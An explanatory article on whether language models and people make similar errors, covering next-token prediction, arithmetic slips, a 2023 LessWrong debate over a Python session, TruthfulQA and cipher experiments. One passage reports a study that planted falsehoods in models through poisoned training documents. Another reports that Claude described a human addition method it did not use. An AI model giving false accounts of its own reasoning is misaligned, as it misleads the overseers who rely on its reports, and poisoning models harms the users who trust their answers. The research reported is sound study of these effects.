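# Do language models and people make the same mistakes? The argument from next-token prediction

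## Next-token prediction and the argument about shared errors

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train them to predict how text written by people continues, and the resulting models can answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Some of their mistakes resemble those of a tired person, such as forgetting a carry in a long sum or guessing confidently at a half-remembered title. Others seem unlike any a person would make. Some researchers and essayists treat the resemblance as a sign that models understand things somewhat as people do, while others think it reveals very little about what happens inside a model.

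### How next-token prediction works

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary that could come next. These one-step predictions multiply into a probability for a whole text:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, the bar means "given", and the product runs over all T positions. A model that produces text by predicting each token from the ones before it is called autoregressive. For example, each word in the text "black cat" might be one token. If the model assigns "black" a probability of 0.001 as the first word and "cat" a probability of 0.02 after "black" (both numbers are invented), the probability of the whole text is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002.

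During training, the model receives real text and, at each position, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "cat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the sum of these penalties over the whole collection of text, an objective that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes out in full. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language around 1950, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so when a training text contains a wrong sum, the model gets a lower penalty by predicting that wrong sum.

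The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It can pick the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In training the model always predicts from real text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can compound, as *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) points out.

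### What developers do after that

A model that has only been through this first stage, called a base model, is bad at conversation. Kelsey Piper's 2026 article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, gives an example from GPT-2, an early and weak model. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. It treated the question as the start of a passage, because in ordinary text a question often isn't followed by an answer.

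Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions followed properly, and then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check on the answer. Reasoning models get further post-training. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the usual method as training on selected examples of written-out reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model then writes intermediate steps before it answers.

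Piper thinks it is misleading to call the finished chatbot a next-token predictor. A reader replied under the article that every language model is one at every stage, and that later training only shifts the distribution of predictions. Their disagreement is partly about what the term means. The finished chatbot still produces one token at a time from a probability distribution, but after reinforcement learning that distribution is no longer trained only to match how human text continues. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call it "often factually incorrect" to say that models train only on next-token prediction, though they add that this stage uses the vast majority of the data and computing power. This complicates the argument about errors, because a current chatbot's mistake may come from either next-token training or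 the later training.

### The argument in steps

Different writers make different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The first stage of training pushes a model towards whatever makes human text more predictable. Being right helps only where the text is right.
2. A model trained this way fills gaps in its knowledge with likely text, so its failures have a recognisable character. They are fluent, plausible and often nearly correct.
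3. People also fill gaps by prediction, and they fail in similar ways.
4. Nobody concludes from a person's slips that the person understands nothing. Similar slips therefore can't show that a model understands nothing.
5. Where the errors match closely, people and models probably process the problem in similar ways, and so probably understand it in similar ways.

Step 4 is the defensive use of shared errors, and step 5 is the positive use. Someone can accept step 4 and reject step 5, which needs far more evidence. Even step 3 is less precise than it looks. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* supports it by comparing a person who misperceives a shape in dim light with a model that invents a plausible citation. Both are cases of gap-filling, but that description is general enough to cover a great many other things.

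"Understanding" has a fairly modest meaning here. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats it as a grasp of how things connect, which lets someone handle new cases and questions about what would happen if something changed. The paper distinguishes a grasp of concepts, of facts about the world, and of the principles that tie many facts together. A pupil who knows the times tables by heart grasps facts, and also grasps a principle if they can work out 43 × 76 and explain why the method works.

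### The defensive use, and how often people get sums wrong

People often cite arithmetic errors as evidence against language models, arguing that anything that understood multiplication would make fewer of them. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) repeats figures from earlier work in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, 4% of four-digit ones and none of the five-digit ones.

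College students don't do especially well either. Ganor-Stern (2018), in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?*, asked 25 of them to solve 20 two-digit by two-digit multiplications, with paper but no calculator or time limit. They worked fast, at about 18 seconds a problem, and got 62% right. Ganor-Stern suspects that adults are out of practice because they rely on calculators.

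That figure is consistent with known error rates for simpler actions. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual human error rate at 1% to 5% for each simple but nontrivial action, such as a calculation or a line of program code. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes perhaps ten such actions, counting the four small products, the carries and the column sums. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, at a 5% error rate, and about 90% at a 1% error rate. The students' error rate per action was therefore within the normal range, near its upper end.

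If getting sums wrong showed that a model doesn't understand multiplication, it would show the same about many students. Hussain and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses a model over an elementary error should, for consistency, remember that people are prone to fallacies and illusions. Millière and Rathkopf make the argument more carefully, using the distinction psychologists draw between competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, and performance on a given occasion. Psychologists accept that a nervous student can fail a test on material the student knows. Researchers who study language models mostly warn that a model may score well without being competent, and seldom consider that a competent model may score badly. A model that has to answer at once, without writing out steps, is like a student who must multiply without pen and paper.

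The defence rebuts a bad argument against understanding but gives no argument for it. A critic can still argue from the kind of errors models make instead of the number. *Language does arithmetic* reports that when adults get simple multiplications wrong, most of their answers are neighbouring entries in the same table, such as 12 or 24 for 3 × 6. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found a quite different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that answered without tools. When it got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Similar-sized models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this pattern. The comparison is rough, since the human finding concerns single-digit facts and the model finding concerns columns of longer products. But a critic would need this sort of evidence,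 which an error rate alone doesn't provide.

A model whose errors are unlike people's may still be competent. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method unlike the human one cannot amount to real competence. For example, a model with a general method for addition can add, even if people don't use that method.

### The positive use, and three explanations for a match

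The positive use treats errors as evidence about process. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) says that one way to estimate how similar people and models are is to compare their error patterns. The intuition behind this is sound. When two solvers both get a sum right, an observer learns almost nothing about how they did it, because there is only one right answer. There are many wrong answers, so two solvers giving the same one is more specific evidence about how they worked.

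Two systems can make the same mistake without working the same way. A teacher who finds the same odd mistake in two exam scripts suspects copying before concluding that the students think alike. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes the general objection with two clocks that show the same time. If one is digital inside, it would be a mistake to conclude that the other must be too. Long addition is a real example. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 for sums of up to 100 digits and found that many wrong answers came from misaligned numbers, as when a child writes one number a column too far to the left. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It takes in digits in groups of three, so the misalignment probably comes from the way the software splits the input, a problem children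 don't have.

A well-known puzzle helps distinguish the possibilities. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents, but about half of people immediately say ten, as Panko recounts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work. Suppose a model also says ten cents.

According to the copying explanation, the model learned the wrong answer from text in which people give it. The most direct example comes from program code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code at places where programmers had once introduced bugs, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because code that led one programmer into a particular bug might lead any solver into it, whether or not the old bug was in the training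 text.

The common-process explanation is that people and models go wrong because they handle the problem in a similar way, perhaps by answering an easier question that resembles the real one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for this explanation in everyday problems of cause and effect. When the experimenters changed a single word so that the correct answer changed, people and models made mistakes in similar places.

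The task explanation attributes shared errors to the problem itself. The puzzle mentions $1.10 and a dollar, and the obvious subtraction gives ten cents, so any hasty solver will tend to give that answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) offers another example, in which three popular models were asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation and all got it wrong. The paper proves that standard training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none, and the proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular network design. A person who had to name the dissertation without knowing its title would also give a plausible but false answer.

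In arithmetic, Bie and colleagues found that models make errors on borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, largely as if each error were independent of the others. If a sum has n such columns and the chance of error on each is p, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a person fills in a chain of n spreadsheet cells without error. It would hold for any solver whose errors are independent, so the accuracy of people and models can decline along the same curve even if they have nothing else in common.

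These explanations make different predictions, so they can be tested. If the model copied its error, the match should weaken on a newly invented problem that no text contains. A model that still gives "ten cents" after the prices have changed is repeating a copied answer. Testing the task explanation requires a third solver, built quite differently but about as accurate. If that solver picks the same wrong answers, the match is not specific to people and language models. A common process is the more likely explanation when the match survives on new problems, is closer than the match with other solvers, and the model's errors shift as human errors do when the conditions change.

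That last test requires comparing the errors themselves, not just checking whether a harder condition lowers both scores. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models standard psychological tasks and found effects in the same direction as people's, but the mistakes behind them were different. In a memory task with decoy items, for instance, models also made many false alarms on items that weren't decoys.

The explanations can also overlap. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and many models show the same pattern with long texts. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the pattern in models to the demands that training places on retrieval. If similar demands shaped human memory, then the task produced the common process, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two is responsible for the pattern.

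### "Just a next-token predictor"

Some critics think there is no need to ask how a model arrives at an answer, because its training objective already settles the question. They hold that a model that learned to predict words has only tallied which words follow which, and doesn't understand what lies behind the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz set out to rebut this view.

Hussain and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for reproduction. Nobody takes this as proof that people can't think, and the mistake is to assume that a simple objective must produce a simple system. They admit that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than a collection of online text, and so better at producing real cognition. They think text could still produce it, and leave the question to experiment.

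Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people confuse the process that shapes a system with how the system works. Evolution shaped the human genome, and the genome gave people learning algorithms. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most important of these constantly predicts the next piece of sensory input. The resulting brain does sums by carrying the one, and someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting sensations. Similarly, AI companies chose next-token prediction as a learning algorithm, and it shaped the model's insides, which need not look like a table of which token tends to follow which. Alexander's example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This task is next-token prediction, and the model performs it by rotating spiral-shaped structures in a six-dimensional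 space.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports similar findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represented candidate rhymes for the end of a couplet's second line before writing that line, and when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". It added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the exact last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

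This is good evidence against the claim that models "just" predict the next token. It also weakens the argument that shared errors show models think like people. If the training objective doesn't determine how a model works inside, then models needn't think like people just because both learned by prediction. Alexander calls the parallel with the brain close but not exact. The addition example is a further reason for caution, because the model described a human method of adding but used a different one.

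The training objective may still affect which mistakes a system makes. Alexander expects each system's strengths and weaknesses to depend on the particular prediction task that shaped it. Experimenters can test this with simple ciphers by keeping the procedure fixed and varying only how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text.

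## A Python session that split opinion in 2023

In 2023 several writers on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, argued over what a language model's mistakes reveal about its thinking. It began with Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had predicted that AI would probably wipe out humanity, partly because artificial minds would be deeply alien. Cannell expected them to be much like human minds because of how developers train them.

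Cannell's reasoning relies on distillation, in which engineers train one neural network on the inputs and outputs of another until the first emulates the second. He regards internet text as a record of what goes into and comes out of human brains, so he thinks a model that learns to predict this text is learning from human thoughts and becomes a partial copy of human minds. He wrote that this view had correctly predicted that models would share people's "cognitive biases, quirks, and limitations". For example, models can write poems and code but struggle to multiply, and they are susceptible to flattery.

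A commenter replied that prediction often leads models to mimic human errors, but not necessarily the thinking behind them. Human thoughts cause some of the text on the internet, so predicting the thoughts is one way to predict the text, but not the only way. A defender of the distillation view answered that every article and story had passed through a brain word by word, and that with enough data a model could fill in whatever the text leaves out. This doesn't answer the objection, because a network distilled from another can match its outputs while computing them differently.

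### The session line by line

Another commenter, faul_sname, offered a small piece of evidence. In an interactive Python session, the user types a line of code and the interpreter, the program that runs the code, prints the result. faul_sname gave the start of such a session to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it predict what the interpreter would print. The model always picked its most probable token. In the table, faul_sname supplied the first output, 8, and the model predicted all the others.

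| Line typed | Output in the session | What Python prints |
|---|---|---|
| `a, b = 3, 5` | nothing | nothing |
| `a + b` | 8 | 8 |
| `a, b = b, a` | nothing | nothing |
| `a * b` | 15 | 15 |
| `a / b` | **1.0** | 1.67 (rounded) |
| `a` | 5 | 5 |
| `a / b` | **1.0** | 1.67 |
| `a` | 5 | 5 |
| `a / b` | **1.0** | 1.67 |
| `b` | 3 | 3 |
| `a / b` | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The first line sets a to 3 and b to 5, and the third swaps them, so a becomes 5 and b becomes 3. The model got the product right, but the product is 15 with or without the swap. For the division, which depends on the order, it predicted 1.0 instead of 1.67. It then gave the correct value of a twice, but each time predicted 1.0 again for the division. It got the division right only after predicting that b was 3. faul_sname found the mistake understandable and compared the late correction to a person noticing a slip. But by then the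 session displayed both values, so the model no longer had to work out what the swap had done.

faul_sname had put this example together in two minutes and had seen better ones. Most of those came from an earlier project, which involved training a small model on Python sessions that kept track of a chess game. That model tended to forget where the pieces were when a game ran long or included an unusual move.

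faul_sname expected that most text that looks like a Python session comes from a real interpreter. Interpreters don't get division wrong, so training would have favoured 1.67 over 1.0. If the model still slips as a careless person would, it probably didn't learn the slip from careless people, whereas a model that repeats a superstition may have learned it from people who believe it, as the copying explanation holds. faul_sname counted this as some evidence that models share human quirks and limitations. It isn't conclusive even against copying, since the training text may also include tutorials and forum posts in which people typed the output from memory.

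### Was it a human mistake?

One reader suggested that 0.6 would have been a more human answer, since someone who forgot the swap would divide 3 by 5. A beginner might get 1.0 by reading the swap as two steps, first copying b into a and then a into b, which leaves 5 in both. But neither mistake fits the model's other answers. Someone who forgot the swap would have given 3 for a, and someone who read it as two steps would have given 25 for the product. A momentary lapse could still explain 1.0, but it could explain almost any other number too.

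The same reader pointed out that it is unclear what the model should predict after the first wrong line. If a session shows 5 divided by 3 as 1.0, either the interpreter is broken or a person is guessing the outputs. Another 1.0 is a sensible prediction in both cases, so only the first one is clearly an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect in long tasks, where models make more errors when the preceding text contains their own earlier errors. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, did better when it could see only the most recent turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

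faul_sname also brought up a kind of failure that doesn't look human at all. The vocabulary of GPT models at that time contained a few strings that had hardly ever occurred in training, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username. A model asked to repeat one of these strings might answer with an unrelated word. A person can read out an unfamiliar name letter by letter, but the model received the whole string as a single token about which it had learned almost nothing. These failures moved faul_sname towards the view that a model is something alien that can produce human behaviour among other kinds. In normal use, however, faul_sname had seen few failures like this and many of the careless kind.

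### The case that the thinking is different

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), another LessWrong post, borrows faul_sname's example and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues, using three thought experiments, that a system can predict a process well without working the same way.

In the first, aliens train a language model on their own internet. The model might think like the aliens, or like models trained on human text. If it thinks like those models, then how a model thinks depends more on the network design and the training than on who wrote the text. The post also allows that all of these minds might be similar.

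In the second, an imaginary model trains on brain scans cut into tokens and predicts the next piece of a thought. It might imitate people better than today's models, and its internal structure might resemble a brain's. This is a reply to the phrase "trained on human thoughts", which would fit the imaginary model, whereas real models learn from logs of human thoughts.

The third model trains only on the output of computer programs, such as log files. A person predicting the next line of a log might guess what program wrote it and run that program mentally. According to the post, a model would probably rely more on patterns from logs it has memorised. But even the person works differently from the computer, since nobody follows a Python program by first translating it into machine instructions. This case is the strongest of the three because people really can predict what Python will print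 without resembling a Python interpreter. Similarly, a model might predict people without resembling a person.

The post's own explanation for the shared errors is that models and inattentive people happen to be about equally good at some prediction tasks, and that some of those tasks have no well-defined right answer. One of its examples is a session that no working interpreter could have produced. A person and a model might continue it the same way for quite different reasons.

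This is a version of the task explanation, and equal skill is the weaker part of it because equal accuracy doesn't lead two solvers to the same wrong answer. If a question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, two unrelated solvers who both get it wrong will agree only one time in ten. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an essay on the same subject, recommends looking for patterns in models' errors, which a single Python session can't reveal.

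The thought experiments also cover only single predictions, not answers that a model reasons its way to in writing, and they don't show that models think differently from people. The post acknowledges this. It claims only that similar mistakes don't imply similar thinking, and the Python interpreter example is enough to establish that.

### Two readings and a proposed test

In a comment under *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, faul_sname noticed that the original remark had two possible meanings. It could mean that models make careless human mistakes because they learned from what people wrote, in which case a model trained on sensor readings wouldn't make them. Or it could mean that a model and a person making a snap judgement are doing the same sort of thing, whatever they learned from.

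faul_sname meant the second, which is the common-process explanation restricted to snap judgements. GPT-4's chess, for instance, seemed closer to that of a blindfolded, slightly drunk grandmaster in a very fast game than to a novice's best effort. The fair comparison for the Python session would therefore be a large number of experienced Python users guessing the next output at once. Someone who sits down to work out careful probabilities is using a different method.

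An experiment could test the second reading. A person would hear a complex but partly predictable sequence as sound, and a transformer, the network design behind current language models, would receive the same sequence as tokens. Both would learn from the first part. If the second reading is right, the same parts of the rest should then be hard for both to predict. Copying couldn't explain such a match, because the sequence would contain no human mistakes. The post's author found the idea interesting but doubted that any comparison of outputs would be convincing without looking inside the model.

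### Experiments close to the proposed test

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, came close to running this experiment. They trained small transformers and, over several experiments, 530 people on the same artificial task. People saw a ring of seven images and seven labels, with one image repeated in the centre, and had to choose its label. The right label was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Participants weren't told this rule and had to learn from feedback. They could either discover the rule or memorise a label for each image.

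The experimenters varied how often each image came up. The r-th most common image appeared with a probability proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0 all images were equally common, which favours learning the rule. At α = 4 the most common image appeared 16 times as often as the next, which favours memorising. The experimenters then used new images to test whether learners knew the rule, and familiar images in new surroundings to test their memory. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

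| Training | Learner | Rule test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| α = 0 | Transformers | nearly 100% | chance |
| α = 4 | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| α = 4 | Transformers | about 10% | nearly 100% |

People and transformers failed under the same conditions, and both switched strategy at around α = 1. The task doesn't force this pattern on every learner, since two older network designs mastered the training trials but never learned the rule, though they can learn such rules under other conditions. Unlike transformers, people learned better when varied examples came early. The experiment is a coarse test of shared errors because it compared the learners' strategies, not the wrong labels they chose.

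Finished chatbots behave less like people on a task of this sort. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), people and two OpenAI models judged sentences in an artificial language. People almost always caught sentences with words in the wrong order, but struggled to learn which marker belonged with which group of words. GPT-4o and o3-mini did about equally well on every type of violation and didn't improve over time. They went wrong by rejecting correct sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. This is evidence against a general likeness between models and people. It is weaker evidence against faul_sname's proposal, in which both learners start from the same material, because these models had already trained on a vast amount of human text.

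Language models and people could also make mistakes in a different order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an invented grammar with broad classes of words divided into narrower ones. One model had learned the broad classes by training step 24,000 but the narrowest only by step 134,000. In between, it treated words as interchangeable when they weren't. Some studies of children describe the reverse order, with a child learning how to use "kick" before grasping the general pattern for action verbs. The comparison is loose, since Wang and colleagues tested no people and their grammar lacked the meanings that children can learn from.

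### A model that learned only arithmetic

Another approach is to remove human writing from the training data and check whether human biases still appear. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model called Arithmetic-GPT on a million computer-generated equations and nothing else. The equations were of the kind needed to value a gamble. A gamble's expected value is

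EV = ∑ pᵢxᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and xᵢ is its payoff. A 50% chance of winning $100 is therefore worth $50. People don't follow this formula exactly. For example, they tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression that used the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs, to predict which gambles people had chosen. On a large set of gambling problems, the regression explained 70.8% of the variation in human choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, a leading psychological account of such choices, and 31.6% for expected value alone. The embeddings also had human-like distortions, including a steeper slope for losses than for gains.

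But Arithmetic-GPT never chose a gamble, and the regression was fitted to human choices. With Llama 3, a much bigger general-purpose model, a regression on the embeddings explained 66.2% of the variation on the same problems, while the model's own choices explained only 14.2%. Correct arithmetic wasn't essential to the fit. When the experimenters scrambled the signs of the answers in the training equations, the figure for Arithmetic-GPT fell only to 61.4%, although on a second set of gambles it dropped by about half.

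Zhu and colleagues also based the training data partly on human behavior, matching the probabilities in the equations to how often English phrases express them, and the amounts to debits from British bank accounts. A version trained on evenly spread numbers predicted choices almost as well, at 69.3%, but its embeddings showed less of the distortion seen in people. So the biases may come partly from the numbers people encounter in daily life.

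The experiment suggests that a model can acquire something like human biases without training on any human text. That would support Cannell's prediction but undermine his reason for it. Models might share people's biases because they have to do similar calculations, even if they aren't distilled from human minds.

### Falsehoods copied from people

Models do copy some mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests how often they do so, using 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer was likely to appear in text like the model's training data. For example, when asked about smashing a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that it brings seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror". GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the right answer is 152,643)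 is a different kind of error, because the model hadn't learned multiplication well enough.

The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. We would expect this if models copy what people write, since a better predictor of human text is also better at predicting human falsehoods. Lin and colleagues checked whether odd phrasing might be responsible instead. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger models also did worse in a model family that they hadn't used to select the questions.

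TruthfulQA's human baseline of 94% comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it doesn't measure how many misconceptions people hold. The questions were also designed to be hard for GPT-3, and 437 of them are what remained after the researchers discarded those it consistently answered correctly. TruthfulQA shows that models repeat falsehoods some people have written down, but it wasn't designed to show whether a model and a given person get the same questions wrong.

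The finding about size is now out of date. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models usually scored highest, and that even base models seemed to improve with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level. Post-training appeared to help a good deal. Progress within a single training run can be less steady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between favoring true answers and favoring ones that only sounded true.

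The test has also lost some of its value. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators responded with a version that offers two answers per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on such shortcuts. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could still pick out the true answers 68.9% of the time from six surface features, chiefly the number of negations. They add that this is partly natural, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) also reports updating 238 entries whose answers were incomplete or out of date.

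Planting falsehoods gives more direct evidence of copying. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and asked them directly about the false facts. At a high dose, the models chose the planted answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. When the same facts mattered to a decision in a game, choices based on the falsehood rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Some models answered the direct question correctly while their decisions still leaned towards the falsehood. Training on corrections restored correct answers about the facts but did not fix the decisions that depended on them.

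## Ciphers, counting and word reversal

Simple ciphers are a good way to study mistakes that a model can't have copied from people. An experimenter can make any number of new coded messages, each with exactly one right answer, and the same method always finds it.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. The reader decodes it by moving each letter back 13 places, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense.

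The probability of the hidden message makes a large difference to how well language models decode it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in rot-13. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The "embers" are traces of next-word prediction that remain when a model is doing something else. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests from two models to five.

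### Starting from the training problem

Researchers often test language models with material made for people, such as college entrance exams or psychology experiments. McCoy and colleagues argue that such tests mainly show what models have in common with people, and can miss weaknesses nobody would think to look for in a person. They prefer to start with the problem a system developed to solve, and call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal.

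Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Traits that evolved for an earlier purpose can also cause trouble in a new setting. People are prone to lower back pain because they inherited a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar problems in models that developed by predicting internet text and are now asked to decode ciphers.

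*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this as a computational-level analysis, which studies the problem a system has to solve rather than the steps it takes. The analysis only predicts which problems will be hard, so it is compatible with Scott Alexander's point that a training objective doesn't determine how a model works inside.

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about tasks where the probability of the text shouldn't matter. Models should do better when the right answer is likely as ordinary text (output probability) and when the task is common in the training text (task frequency). They should sometimes also do better when the text they receive is likely (input probability), but this effect should be weaker. These predictions are about relative difficulty and don't imply that models can't handle the harder cases.

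### How a likely wrong answer wins

The prediction about output probability comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with background expectations. Let the input be the coded message and the output a candidate for the hidden one. Then

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when we compare them:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

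The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this coded message if the candidate is the original text. P(output) is the prior, the probability of the candidate as a piece of text before considering the coded message.

In a shift cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the right message and 0 for all others. Zero times any prior is zero, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a neural network learns its estimates from examples, and they are rarely exactly zero. If a wrong message's likelihood is slightly above zero, a large enough prior can put it ahead of the right one.

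One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by a single letter. Suppose the model reads the code imperfectly, so that the likelihood is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and suppose "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence. (All these numbers are invented.)

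| Candidate | Likelihood | Relative prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| changed | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 92% |

A model that samples its answer would write the wrong word about 92% of the time, even though its reading of the code favoured the right one by nine to one. A model that always picks the most probable word, as the models in these experiments did, would get it wrong every time. If the hidden word had been "changed", a sampling model with the same reading skill would have been right 99.9% of the time. If the sampling model read the code better, with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, it would write the wrong word only about 9% of the time.

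McCoy and colleagues claim that a model should behave as if it calculated a likelihood and a prior separately, whether or not it does.

The other two predictions depend on when the likelihood will be least accurate. A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its estimates for that task should be poor. It has seen few examples of a rare input too, but neural networks usually work well on new inputs that resemble old ones. Input probability should therefore matter mainly when the answer depends on knowing that particular input.

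Any solver with uncertain evidence and a sense of which sentences are common should make this error, whether or not it is a language model. Someone reading the same sentence in smudged handwriting would probably also read "changed", and with real letters would usually be right. So if people and models both make the error, the task explanation is enough to account for the match.

### Eleven tasks and five models

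In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Besides shift ciphers, the tasks included reversing the order of words, counting words or letters, sorting a list, forming acronyms, translating into Pig Latin and giving a public figure's birthday. Another task was to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Most of the tasks can be done with a simple procedure that works equally well on any text. The researchers chose tasks they expected models to make mistakes on, because there is nothing to compare when every answer is right.

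Models read tokens rather than letters, but this doesn't seem to explain their failures on ciphers. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both got more than 99% right.

McCoy and colleagues built the test sentences in three steps. First, they took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then used another language model to replace some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all but the first and last words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows some of the results they report for GPT-4 on these and other materials.

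| Task | What varied | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing words | Output probability | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles | Output probability | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Input probability | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task frequency | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding different shifts | Task frequency | 50% or more | under 3% |

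Output probability affected accuracy in nearly every combination of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, none of which it decoded, and Claude 3 on acronyms. In the experiment that produced "changed" for "chanted", the researchers replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely but grammatical one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. Such errors are hard to notice because the result reads well. McCoy and colleagues advise caution whenever the correct output may be unusual text.

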